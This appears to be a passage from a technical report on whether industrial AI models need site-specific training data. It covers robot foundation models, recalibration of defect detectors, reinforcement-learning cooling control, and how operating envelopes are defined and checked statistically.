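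Kim and colleagues' own tests show more directly that the design of the system mattered. They fine-tuned π0.5, the model that Siemens used, on the same insertion and soldering data and on an equally small set of gripping demonstrations. They tested each method 150 times on each task. Neuromeka's system succeeded more than 99% of the time on every task. π0.5 did worse on all three, and on cable insertion it was also less reliable than a conventional program that located the cable and the hole with a camera. In the gripping task, it usually reached the motor but often held it at the wrong angle.

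A plain imitation model given full images also did worse than Neuromeka's system, and earlier versions of it were easily distracted by cables that the robot had already soldered. The close-ups remove that distraction, so the model doesn't need extra data to learn to ignore it. These tests are biased because the same team built the winning system and chose the settings for its rivals. They also provide little evidence of how π0.5 would perform with ten hours of data.

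The stations also differed in how they handled what a camera can't see. Neuromeka's station has a force sensor under the motor that detects a stuck cable, which looks almost the same to the camera as an inserted one. The robot then pulls the cable back a few millimetres and tries again. The Siemens robot had no comparable check for a part hidden under a manual.

Both projects depended on a suitable way to divide the task. Kim and colleagues expect their approach to need substantially more data for jobs with no clear steps or no obvious feature to zoom in on. A pile of transparent bags may be such a case.

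### Recalibration from eight good images

A factory may have no labelled defects from a new site. Han and colleagues' SPARC correction, which raised an inspection detector's scores on shifted benchmarks, needs only two to eight images of products confirmed to be good. It leaves the model's learned parameters unchanged, so it is recalibration, not site-specific training.

Most of these detectors first turn each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, called features. SPARC looks at one patch position at a time and compares its features across the good images. It assumes that any differences between them come from harmless variation such as lighting. When a new image arrives, it removes variation of the same kind:

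f_corrected = f − V Vᵀ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features for the new patch, μ is the average for the good images, and the columns of V are the directions in which the good images differ.

Suppose each patch has only two features, brightness and roughness, and two images of good parts give (10, 3) and (14, 3). They differ only in brightness, and their average is (12, 3). A good part under a bright lamp might give (20, 3), which SPARC corrects to (12, 3), so the detector no longer flags it. A scratch that gives (12, 9) stays at (12, 9), so the detector still flags it. But a burn mark that gives (20, 3) is also corrected to (12, 3), and the detector misses it.

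With eight images, SPARC can remove at most seven of the many directions in real features, so part of the signal from most defects should remain. Across seven detectors, SPARC raised the image-level score by an average of 13.8 percentage points on the two benchmarks with changed conditions, but PatchCore gained only 2.2 points on the aero-engine blades, far less than SubspaceAD. On two benchmarks without a deliberate change in conditions, the average effect ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

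Han and colleagues also compared SPARC with a common form of adaptation that recomputes a network's internal averages from the new images. With the same eight images and three detectors, recomputing the averages lowered the image-level score by 0.5 points on the shifted benchmarks, while SPARC raised it by 12.9. A version that mixed old and new averages was better than SPARC at marking where a defect is.

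These gains may be somewhat larger than a factory would get. The eight images came from the same pool as the test images, so some test images could show the same physical scene as one of the eight under different lighting. When Han and colleagues removed all such images, the gains in detecting defects shrank but stayed positive for most detectors.

SPARC still improved detection on average when three of the eight images chosen as good showed defects, although fewer such mistakes were enough to make it worse at locating defects. It needs each part of the product to appear in the same place in every image. It can also do harm if good products naturally vary, because it removes variation that the detector may need.

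### Learned control of cooling plants

A control model has to predict what would happen if it did something else, so confirmed examples of normal operation are not enough. Luo and colleagues describe this problem in a 2022 project by DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane. They used reinforcement learning to run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply cold water to a university campus and to a large building with shops and flats.

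Every five minutes, the controller evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded those that broke a limit or seemed likely to, and usually picked the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the controller treated differences between their outputs as a sign of uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising combination with a less certain prediction, to gain new information.

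The team had no accurate simulator. It had several months of records from the existing rule-based controller, but that controller had kept many settings the same throughout. Suppose the controller always ran two pumps and the plant used 100 units of energy. A model that predicts 100 units regardless of the number of pumps would fit these records, and so would one that predicts 60 units plus 20 per pump. For one pump, the first would predict 100 units and the second 80.

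The networks often ignored the settings completely, so their predictions were accurate on the old records but useless for choosing new settings. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy changed as engineers would expect. They combined a few dozen of these checks into a test, which they largely relied on to decide whether to use a new model.

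The team then cut the model's sensor readings from 176 to 50. This still wasn't enough for some relationships, so they dropped the old records and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, even though there were about ten times as many old records. The plant produced only around 300 new data points a day, and the managers expected the learned controller to match the old controller within weeks.

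In each three-month trial, the learned and conventional controllers alternated daily. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, after adjusting for weather and demand. Trane had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the savings might be larger compared with an average plant. But the trials took place between seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity. The trials were also too short to show which of the fixes had mattered.

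*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem at a commercial data centre in China. The records there were also narrow, because they came from conventional controllers. The researchers gave the model some physical knowledge in advance, such as which cooling units affect which temperature sensors. The operator let it control only four of the eleven units in a room at first, then six, and finally all of them.

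Over about 2,000 hours, the team recorded no breach of the temperature limits and reported a 14% to 21% reduction in the ratio of electricity used by the air-cooling units to that used by the servers. The model saved energy mainly by slowing the fans while opening the cold-water valves slightly more, which can add a little to the energy used elsewhere to chill the water. The largest reduction came from comparing autumn operation with conventional control in May.

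There is less evidence from everyday use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats Luo and colleagues' work as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. The best-known figure in the field is the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the report drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what operators could achieve at their own facilities.

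Some companies work around the shortage of site data by training first in simulation. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that learning on the live site risked overheating, so the company trained its controller offline on a simulator. According to Phaidra, a vendor led by former DeepMind staff, a controller trained in simulation outperformed one that experts had tuned, and improved further after several hours of learning on the live system. GeekWire reports that Phaidra has been working with the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Applied Digital to test and deploy its approach.

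### The limits of site data

To test whether site data closes most of the gap, a team would need three scores on the same task: the model's score in its original conditions, and its scores at the site before and after training there. Neither the Siemens nor the Neuromeka study reports all three. *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment* (Skrodelis, 2026) describes a laboratory project at the University of Tartu in which π0.5 did not work on a new robot arm without further training. After fine-tuning on local data, it got 80% of the way through a pick-and-place task on average. Skrodelis trained 87 versions of the model to reach that result.

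The benefit was also narrow. When Skrodelis changed one condition at a time, such as the camera position, the colour of the table or the wording of the instruction, average progress fell to 40%. The robot never completed the task in any of the 17 changed conditions. Local training had shifted the range of conditions in which the model worked reliably to the new set-up, but had not widened it much.

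A model can learn from accidental features of the place where people collected its data. Skrodelis gives the example of a driving model that learned to brake when an indicator light came on, instead of reacting to pedestrians, because the light was a good clue in its training data. A factory has many clues like this, such as a worker's glove that appears only when a bag needs repositioning, and more data from the same factory will reinforce the model's reliance on them.

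Learning an accidental feature of a site can be useful for a while. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F, the highest temperature allowed. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, above the limit, until the model adjusted.

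Site data also contains few failures, because factories try to avoid them. At a plant with a 0.2% defect rate, collecting 50 defective parts would require inspecting around 25,000, and rare types of defect might still be missing. Staging failures is quicker, but people stage only the ones they can think of. Neuromeka, for example, seems not to have anticipated that a cable could snap into its hole and slide out again until it happened in production.

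Collecting the data uses equipment and people that could be producing something. The 2,535 episodes at Siemens average about 14 seconds each, which comes to about ten hours of recordings from a two-week visit. Most of the visit went on setting up, resetting the bags, checking the recordings, training and testing. A plant that can't stop, such as a data centre, may let the model control only part of the equipment for months.

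Training data also goes out of date. Dirt and mineral deposits make chillers less efficient over months or years, and their efficiency jumps back up when someone cleans them. During Luo and colleagues' trials, engineers also changed the software that passed the controller's commands to the equipment, more than once. Daily retraining helps, but old data can outweigh the new. If someone cleans a chiller after the controller has trained on three months of records, the next week's data makes up only about 7% of the training set. Deleting the old records would leave about 2,000 data points, too few to cover most weather and demand conditions. Each retraining also produces a different model, which needs to be tested again.

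## Alternatives to training at every site

Collecting data and training and retesting a model at every plant is expensive, so suppliers look for ways to avoid it. A developer can train a general model on data varied enough to cover most of the conditions at a new site, or specialise a model for industrial work but not for a particular plant. An integrator can also build each site to resemble the model's training conditions.

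### The case that site data is a passing need

Recent robot models suggest that the need for local data may be temporary. Helix 02, a model from the Californian humanoid-robot maker Figure, depended on data from the places where the robot would work, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). In September 2026, Figure reported that its next model, Helix 2.5, had done chores in 30 homes where the company had collected no data.

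Models also now need less data to learn a new task. Generalist AI pretrains its robot models on recordings from devices that people wear while they work, then adapts them to a particular robot and task. IoT Tech News (2026) reports that during GEN-1.5's pretraining, the number of training steps the model needed for a new task fell from hundreds to tens and eventually to one.

Progress has been faster than some specialists expected. A researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had set robots a series of tests and thought that inserting a key would require a sense of force. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did it using only cameras, after people had demonstrated the task hundreds of times. The company's later general model, π0.7, makes a peanut-butter sandwich or turns a shirt inside out about as well as models fine-tuned for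 those tasks.

If these trends continue, a plant may soon need only a written instruction or a single demonstration to set up a model. The developer would pay for the data once, and every site would benefit. A model trained on data from a thousand plants should also work better after a camera is moved than one trained on data from a single plant.

### A new place, a new task and a new robot

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for the research organisation Epoch AI, found little evidence of transfer. Most demonstrations used robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting. Of six household tasks, only folding laundry and tidying a bedroom had good evidence of transfer to new homes and objects. Industrial developers rarely measured transfer.

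Later results fill part of this gap, but companies use "zero-shot", meaning without specific training, to describe different achievements. In Figure's *Helix*, the term refers to picking up new objects. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, it means a robot learned to navigate from videos of people, without any robot data. For Helix 2.5, it means doing chores in new homes with new objects, though the robot had already learned those chores elsewhere.

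| Test | New place | New task | New robot | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5: three household chores | Yes | No | No | 56% |
| π0.7: folding shirts on a larger robot | Not tested | No | New to this task | 80% |
| GEN-1: three jobs, after about an hour of robot data each | Not tested | Yes, before that hour | Yes, before that hour | 99% |
| GEN-1.5: ten short jobs, after one demonstration | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | 59% |

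A factory whose robot and job are similar to those in the model's training mainly needs evidence that the model works in new places. If the factory also uses a different robot arm and makes an unusual product, that evidence is not enough.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, a collection of videos people record of their everyday activities with a phone app or a wearable camera. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports that Index has more than 86,000 active contributors a week and grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. Figure then trained the model to collect toys, fold towels and make beds, using data from other places. This took half as much task-specific data as Helix 02 needed, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

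Figure fixed the test's scoring in advance and used one unchanged version of the model for each chore. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, or fold every towel so that its corners met to within an inch. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

This score is consistent with much higher reliability at each step. If a robot picks up each toy successfully 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will collect all 14 toys in about 56% of attempts. A factory job with a single step might therefore succeed much more often, although a 96% success rate would still mean one failure in every 25 parts.

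Figure also trained a second model on the same chore data but without the Index videos. It succeeded in 9% of attempts (Леви gives 8.3%). Since everything else was the same, the difference is good evidence that the videos helped. But this second model started from random numbers, whereas Helix 02 had started from a model already trained on images and text. The comparison therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much it adds to the usual pretraining on images and text.

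Neither model was trained on data from the 30 homes, so the test can't show what local data would have added. If a version trained with an hour of data from each home had scored 58%, that hour would hardly have been worth collecting, whereas a score of 95% would mean that local data was still essential.

Rivière and Denain report that the older π0.5 model, after training in about 104 homes, performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. This is the most direct support for the view that varied training data can replace local data. However, π0.5 often failed on its first try, and matching a locally trained model at tidying a bedroom does not show that a model is good enough for a production line.

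### How π0.7 learns from mixed data

Varied data usually includes poor data. If half the demonstrations show a slow, clumsy way to fold a shirt and half show a quick one, an ordinary model may learn a mixture that works worse than either. To avoid this, Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model can then learn from failures without treating them as examples to copy. In use, the prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

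The prompt can also include images of the near future. A second model generates images of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as a gripper holding the edge of a shirt, and π0.7 produces the movements that lead there. Because the second model was trained on web images and videos, it can sometimes generate an image of a step that isn't in π0.7's robot data.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and on all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as lower-quality demonstrations were added, while models trained without them could get worse. In another test, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data reduced performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

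An earlier experiment by Physical Intelligence also suggests that varied training data helps. In a test outside its training conditions, the π0.5 model followed 94% of instructions, compared with 33% for a version trained without recordings made by other robots in many different homes.

π0.7 still fails more often at unfamiliar work. It often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training data, but in 60% to 80% of attempts when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new.

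The shirt-folding test used a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier than the robots in the laundry data. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced remote operators who had never folded shirts with these arms. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had tilted the gripper. This transfer is impressive, but the operators were making their first attempts, and a factory would let its operators practise.

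π0.7's training data included other jobs done with the arms. The arms run at 20 commands a second, and the other robots run at 50. A model trained on data from both is better prepared than the models in the hardware-change benchmarks, which had not been trained on the new control rate.

Much of π0.7's skill also comes from specialised models that Physical Intelligence trained earlier. The company used reinforcement learning to train separate models for jobs such as making espresso and folding boxes, then added recordings of those models at work to π0.7's training data. The customer avoids the fine-tuning because the developer has already done it. This works well for jobs that many customers share, but the developer is less likely to have trained a model for a job that exists at only one plant.

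A person can coach a robot through longer unfamiliar jobs in words. Ai and colleagues verbally guided π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time, then used the instructions to train a planner that could give them without a person. They collected no new recordings of arm movements. A plant could use the same method to teach the order of its own steps, provided that the model could already do each one. Ai and colleagues warn that the training dataset is so large that it is hard to know which tasks are really new, since related skills may appear in it under other names.

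### An hour of robot data, or one demonstration

Generalist AI released GEN-1 in April 2026. The company pretrained the model on half a million hours of human activity and no robot data, then trained it on about an hour of robot data for each task. It compares GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version that had no pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
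| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist AI's headline figures of 19%, 64% and 99% are the averages for these three tasks, so they don't describe robot work in general. The company says some other tasks did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need more than 99% to be useful.

An hour of data is a tenth of what the Siemens team recorded for its bag-packing robot, so GEN-1 could greatly reduce the recording needed for site-specific training. Its published comparisons show that a job takes little data to learn, but they don't include moving a trained robot to another building, so they don't show whether an hour recorded at one plant would be enough for the next.

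GEN-1.5 can start from even less data. A person demonstrates a task once with handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task without further training. Across ten short tasks, such as unzipping a pencil pouch or stacking two cups, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of data, the average was 83%.

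Five minutes of data thus removed more than half of the failures, so even this model benefits from further training. Generalist AI also considers skills learned from a single demonstration more brittle than those learned through fine-tuning. A demonstration recorded at the plant with the plant's own parts is still site data, so learning from it eliminates only the training run.

GEN-1.5 also improvised more often when it had fewer training steps. One version, fine-tuned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, was handed a dustpan and used it to lift the block. Others, trained to handle a single block, sometimes began sorting several blocks by colour. Improvising may help a robot deal with an unexpected jam, but a packing line that needs mixed colours in each box would have to stop the sorting. Generalist AI itself describes such behaviour as a possible liability, because each user decides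 what counts as success. A plant may therefore need some local training to teach a capable robot what not to do.

### Simulated and randomised training data

Developers can also create variety in a simulator. In domain randomisation, software changes conditions such as lighting, friction and the weight of objects from one practice run to the next. If the range is wide enough, the conditions at a real site fall within it. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body movement controller trained this way, entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments.

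In a simulator, a developer can vary conditions that extra photographs can't capture. For example, they can rotate every command by 10°, as a calibration fault would, and let the model practise correcting for it. The model has to recognise the fault from how the arm moves, so it needs some memory of the last few moments.

Training for every possible condition can also make a robot too cautious for the actual one. Suppose two gripper fingers lift a 1 kg package. Each finger must press with a force of at least

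F = mg / (2μ)

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ measures the friction between finger and package. If μ can be as low as 0.2, the safe choice is about 25 newtons. At a plant where μ is always 0.8, about 6 newtons would do, so a robot trained to be safe everywhere squeezes four times as hard as necessary and may crush soft packaging. It could avoid this by sensing when the package starts to slip. Otherwise, a simple measurement of friction at the plant would help more than another million simulated runs.

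Rivière and Denain find that simulation transfers to reality better for navigation than for handling objects. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off course, but it can't pick up a glass with an error that large, and navigation involves no contact forces to model. Simulating a particular plant accurately also requires data from that plant, as it did at Yokkaichi.

### A model specialised in industrial work

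Lejoin Intelligence's *KUAVO-VLA-1.0* (2026) describes a model specialised for one type of robot and for factory work, but not for a single task. People remotely controlled a Kuavo humanoid for 680 hours across 100 industrial tasks. Lejoin used the recordings to retrain a general model, LingBot-VLA-2.0, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each test task. For comparison, it fine-tuned the original model on the same task demonstrations for the same number of steps. Each version made 15 attempts at each task on a real robot.

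| Measure | General model | With industrial training first |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 20 industrial tasks | 14.0% | 49.7% |
| Success on 5 tasks absent from the 680 hours | 25.3% | 42.7% |
| Average progress on those 5 tasks | 49.7% | 76.2% |

The gain on the 20 industrial tasks is large, but the 680 hours included those tasks. The specialised model therefore had 30 training passes over each task's demonstrations, compared with 20 for the general model, and was also trained on 544 hours of other industrial work.

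The results on the five new tasks avoid this problem but are less certain. The specialised model succeeded more often on two tasks, less often on two and equally often on one. Sorting snacks, where success rose from 0% to 73.3%, accounts for almost 15 of the 17 percentage points of average improvement. The evidence on partial progress is stronger, because the specialised model got further on all five tasks.

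The 680 hours also gave the model a lot of training on the Kuavo, the robot used in the tests, so some of the gain may come from training on its arms rather than on factory work. Lejoin could have separated the two effects by training another copy on 680 hours of household work with the same robot.

Precise work remained difficult, and the specialised model succeeded at assembly and insertion tasks only 6.7% of the time. None of the four models that Lejoin tested ever fitted a column into a ring, although the specialised one completed half of that task's scored steps and the others about 5%. The specialised model plans five seconds of movement at a time without looking at new images, which may leave too little chance to correct a misaligned part. Lejoin describes it as far from ready to run unattended on a production line.

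This approach does not yet replace local data. The industrial tasks had an average of 6.8 hours of their own demonstrations, and the five new ones had two hours. Lejoin also reports no test at a plant absent from the training data. The results do support collecting industrial data once so that later task training achieves more. The 680 hours equal the recordings from 68 projects the size of the one at Siemens, so a supplier would need to reuse them widely to recover the cost.

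### Building the site to match the model

An integrator can also reduce the physical differences between sites. A fixture is a holder, often with pins or shaped edges, that forces every part into the same position. A part that could otherwise lie anywhere in a 40 mm square, at any angle, might then vary in position by less than a millimetre. An enclosure keeps out daylight, and lamps inside it provide a set brightness. The integrator can photograph the same grey card at each site and adjust the lamps until the pictures match.

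The camera mount matters just as much, because if a camera one metre from a part turns by 1°, the centre of its view moves by about 17 mm. Fixing the camera and the part holder to the same rigid frame keeps their relative positions constant, even when the frame is moved to another building. A supplier that ships the robot, camera, lamps and fixture as one unit reproduces much of the laboratory setup at the customer's site.

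BMW adapted its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for a ten-month trial of an earlier Figure robot in 2025. It added safety barriers and partitions and improved the building's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds.

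Standardising a site makes it less flexible. A new product shape may need a new fixture, and staff have to swap fixtures between products. If a line changes fixtures six times in an eight-hour shift and each change takes five minutes, it loses 30 minutes, or about 6% of its production time. Someone also has to load the parts into the fixture, which may be the hardest step. A fixture for single bags would not have helped the Siemens robot pick one bag out of a tangled pile. Some buildings can't fit the standard layout, as Amazon found when wiring prevented it from matching the camera view.

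Complete standardisation can remove the reason for using a learned model. If every part arrives in the same place and needs the same movement, a conventional program is usually cheaper and more reliable. Rivière and Denain similarly argue that purpose-built automation will outperform robots trained for a single task.

Learned models are most useful where the station stays the same but the objects vary. Rivière and Denain describe warehouse picking as the clearest example. Amazon's Vulcan robot handles items as varied as books and bags of sweets, but it works at a fixed station in an area without people, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists they interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%. A supplier may be able to copy a station like this from one warehouse to another with little new training. Copying the station helps less with inspection,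 because even with identical lamps and cameras, the model still has to learn which scratches a new customer will accept.

### Findings that would make site data unnecessary

A direct test would run one fixed model at plants that contributed none of its training data and compare it with copies fine-tuned on each plant's data. All versions would do the same production job at normal speed, using the plant's own equipment. If the fine-tuned copies were not better by enough to matter to the operator, local training would be a waste of money for that job.

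To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 99.0% and 99.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 4,700 attempts with each version. At the BMW robot's pace of one attempt every 50 seconds, that is about 65 hours per version, which is long for a laboratory experiment but less than three days of continuous running on a production line.

The number of plants tested matters too. If a model worked well at 30 plants chosen at random, it could, at 95% confidence, still fail at up to about 10% of other plants. Thirty homes are therefore a good start for Helix 2.5, but even a perfect score in all 30 would not justify skipping local training everywhere.

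The decisive test for inspection would give a general model a new customer's written specification and compare it, on the same parts, with a model trained on that customer's labelled examples. If the general model did equally well across many customers with different standards, suppliers would no longer need local labels to teach it each customer's standard.

Such results would remove the need to train on site data. An operator would still have to collect some cases from the plant and check the model's answers on them, because unlabelled data alone can't establish the model's error rate there.

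## The operating envelope and how to check it

Tests at a plant show how well a model works under the conditions tested. If the plant later installs a new lamp or runs a different product, the operator needs to know whether the results still apply. An operating envelope is a written list of the conditions in which tests have shown a system to perform acceptably. An envelope check compares present conditions with that list, before or during operation. The fourth premise, that tests and checks catch most of what remains, depends partly on how well these comparisons work.

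### How an envelope differs from other limits

The envelope can be smaller or larger than the range of training conditions. A model may miss too many cracks in tests at 300 lux (lux measures how much light falls on a surface) even though its training set included photographs taken at that light level. The envelope then excludes 300 lux. A model may also pass tests at a line speed that its training data lacked, and the envelope can then include that speed.

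A machine's rated limits describe what its hardware can withstand. A robot arm rated for 10 kg and 2 metres a second won't break at those values, but its AI model may have passed tests only with 0.5 kg bags at 0.5 metres a second.

Carmakers use a related idea, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the automated-driving standard SAE J3016, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", such as certain roads or times of day. Tests still have to confirm that the system works under those conditions.

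It also leaves out what people have to do. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, point out that approval of an autonomous ship usually covers one area, so moving the ship or changing its owner may require a costly new approval. A factory that moves a robot cell to another building faces much the same problem. Rødseth and colleagues propose approving an envelope that includes human responsibilities and covers any area whose conditions fall within it. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, also includes in the envelope the system's configuration and how it switches between states.

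### An envelope for an inspection cell

The table gives an envelope for an imaginary cell that photographs plastic housings on a conveyor and looks for scratches.

| Condition | Allowed | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the part | 500 to 1,000 lux | Camera reads a grey card every hour | People inspect until staff have adjusted the lamps |
| Camera pose | Within 0.5 mm and 0.1° of its reference | Software locates four marks on the frame every 100 parts | Line stops for maintenance |
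| Part types | Housings H1 and H2, by customer A's standard | Order number from the production schedule | People inspect the order |
| Conveyor speed | 0.3 to 0.6 metres a second | Speed sensor, continuously | Controller corrects the speed; people inspect the affected parts |
| Software | Model 4.2, camera firmware 1.8 | Digital fingerprint of the files at start-up | Cell does not start |
| Surface of the part | Dry and free of oil | Operator looks at ten parts an hour | Staff wipe the parts |
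| Staff | An inspector within five minutes' reach | Shift roster | Line stops if people need to inspect |

An entry such as "good lighting" would be useless because nobody could tell when the cell no longer met it. The software row is strict because an update can change how the camera sharpens its pictures, and a retrained model may make new mistakes. Either change calls for new tests. A person does the surface check, so oily housings could pass for almost an hour, or up to 3,600 parts at one part a second, before anyone noticed.

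If tests don't support the first draft of an envelope, the developer may need to restrict the conditions further, according to University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles. Here, that could mean dropping housing H2 from the envelope.

### Why separate limits fail

The sample table has a flaw. Suppose the camera lengthens its exposure in dim light, from 0.5 milliseconds at 1,000 lux to 1 millisecond at 500 lux. The part moves while the shutter is open, so the picture blurs by the part's speed times the exposure time.

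| Conveyor speed | Blur at 1,000 lux | Blur at 500 lux |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres a second | 0.15 mm | 0.3 mm |
| 0.6 metres a second | 0.3 mm | 0.6 mm |

Motion blur increases with conveyor speed and with the longer exposures needed in dim light. If the model misses scratches once the blur exceeds 0.4 mm, it can work in dim light or with a fast conveyor, but not with both together. The envelope should therefore limit the blur itself instead of setting separate limits for light and speed.

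Separate limits can also raise too many false alarms. If a process has 20 independent measurements and each limit includes the central 95% of normal values, a normal cycle stays within all 20 limits with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Almost two-thirds of normal cycles therefore raise an alarm. Widening each limit to about 3 standard deviations on either side of the average reduces the false alarm rate to about 5%, but larger departures from normal then go undetected.

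However wide they are, separate limits can't detect a broken relationship between measurements. Suppose two temperature sensors on the same pipe normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. One now reads 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the other 1.5 below. Each reading is normal on its own, but one sensor is probably faulty. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the combination is:

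D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of readings, μ contains their averages, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. For two readings a and b, in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²) = (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 = 90

If the readings follow a normal distribution, 95% of pairs recorded during normal operation have a squared distance below 5.99. If both sensors had read +1.5, the squared distance would have been 2.3, well below that threshold. The difference between these two sensors has a standard deviation of 0.32 during normal operation, so a difference of 3 is more than nine standard deviations.

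Engineers plot a version of this distance, called Hotelling's T², on control charts. *Multivariate Control Chart*, from the statistics software maker JMP, gives the example of a tall woman with small feet, who stands out because tall women tend to have long feet, even if neither measurement is unusual alone.

The distance doesn't always identify the faulty sensor. In an example from CRAN's *Multivariate charts*, a guide to a package for the statistics language R, a reactor's pressure sensor gets stuck. The joint chart raises only one alarm after hour 80, at hour 97. The guide reports that pressure typically contributes most to the distance in this period, but temperature contributes more at the alarm.

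A joint limit can also miss a large departure in one measurement. With 20 independent measurements, the squared distance averages 20 in normal cycles and its 95% limit is 31.4. A measurement 3.3 standard deviations from its average adds only about 11, so the total stays under the limit more than 60% of the time. A separate limit of 3 standard deviations on that measurement would catch the departure every time. A plant can use both kinds of limit, but for the joint limit it needs enough data to estimate the 210 variances and covariances of 20 measurements.

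A large distance means only that a combination of conditions is unusual, and many unusual combinations are harmless. Conditions that occur every day can still cause problems, such as a 0.6 mm blur that hides scratches.

### Checks before start-up

The simplest checks run before production and need no machine learning. The cell compares file fingerprints, reads the order number, photographs the grey card and locates the marks on the frame. When one fails, staff know where to look for the cause.

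Staff can also run a few reference parts through the cell. If they run ten parts known to be defective and the model catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ten parts are enough to reveal a gross fault, such as an out-of-focus lens, but not a gradual loss of accuracy.

A robot cell can test for hardware changes that no camera shows while the arm is still. It can command a 100 mm movement and measure where the gripper ends up; a 5° calibration fault would put it almost 9 mm to one side. It can also count how many commands the controller carries out each second.

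After these checks have passed, sunlight can come through an open door or an unexpected part can appear. Detecting such changes requires checks that run alongside the model.

### Distance and reconstruction-error checks

Even a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, which makes the distance formula impractical, so run-time checks compress the image first. Abbassi and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the image from them. It reduced each stick or bottle image to 64 numbers, to which they added a histogram showing how common each range of pixel values was. An isolation forest then rejected unusual combinations. It splits the data at random and treats a case as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest.

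The table compares this distribution filter with the confidence filter on images from the periods when the models were performing badly.

| Line and filter | Wrong answers stopped | Share of all images rejected | Rejected images with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks, confidence | 30% | 18% | 60% |
| Sticks, distribution | 43% | 29% | 64% |
| Sticks, both | 63% | 41% | 64% |
| Bottles, confidence | 7% | 4% | 45% |
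| Bottles, distribution | 77% | 59% | 58% |
| Bottles, both | 83% | 63% | 57% |

The distribution filter helped much more with the bottles than with the sticks. Light from the surrounding hall had changed the bottle images, and a new kind of defect had appeared, an open mark in the bottle's body. On the stick line, a damaged ink dispenser had smudged the prints, which changed the images less.

Abbassi and colleagues built the filters to choose images for retraining, where discarding a good image does little harm. On a production line, however, a person has to look at a bottle for each rejected image. Many of these rejections may still be right for an envelope check, since the images had changed even where the model performed well.

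Other checks use the rebuilding error. A network trained to rebuild only normal pictures should make larger errors on anything unfamiliar, but the error alone doesn't show what caused it. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, altered the brightness, colour and background of normal pictures and found the 32 directions, out of 768, in which the image features moved most. On the aero-engine blades, these 32 directions contained 42% of the error in both defective and normal patches, compared with about 4% expected for 32 directions chosen at random.

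An engineer therefore can't tell from the direction of the error whether a lamp or a crack caused it. Removing all 32 directions still helped find defective blades, because it shrank the errors of defective and normal patches by similar proportions. Cao and colleagues reached an image-level AUROC of 91.0% on that benchmark.

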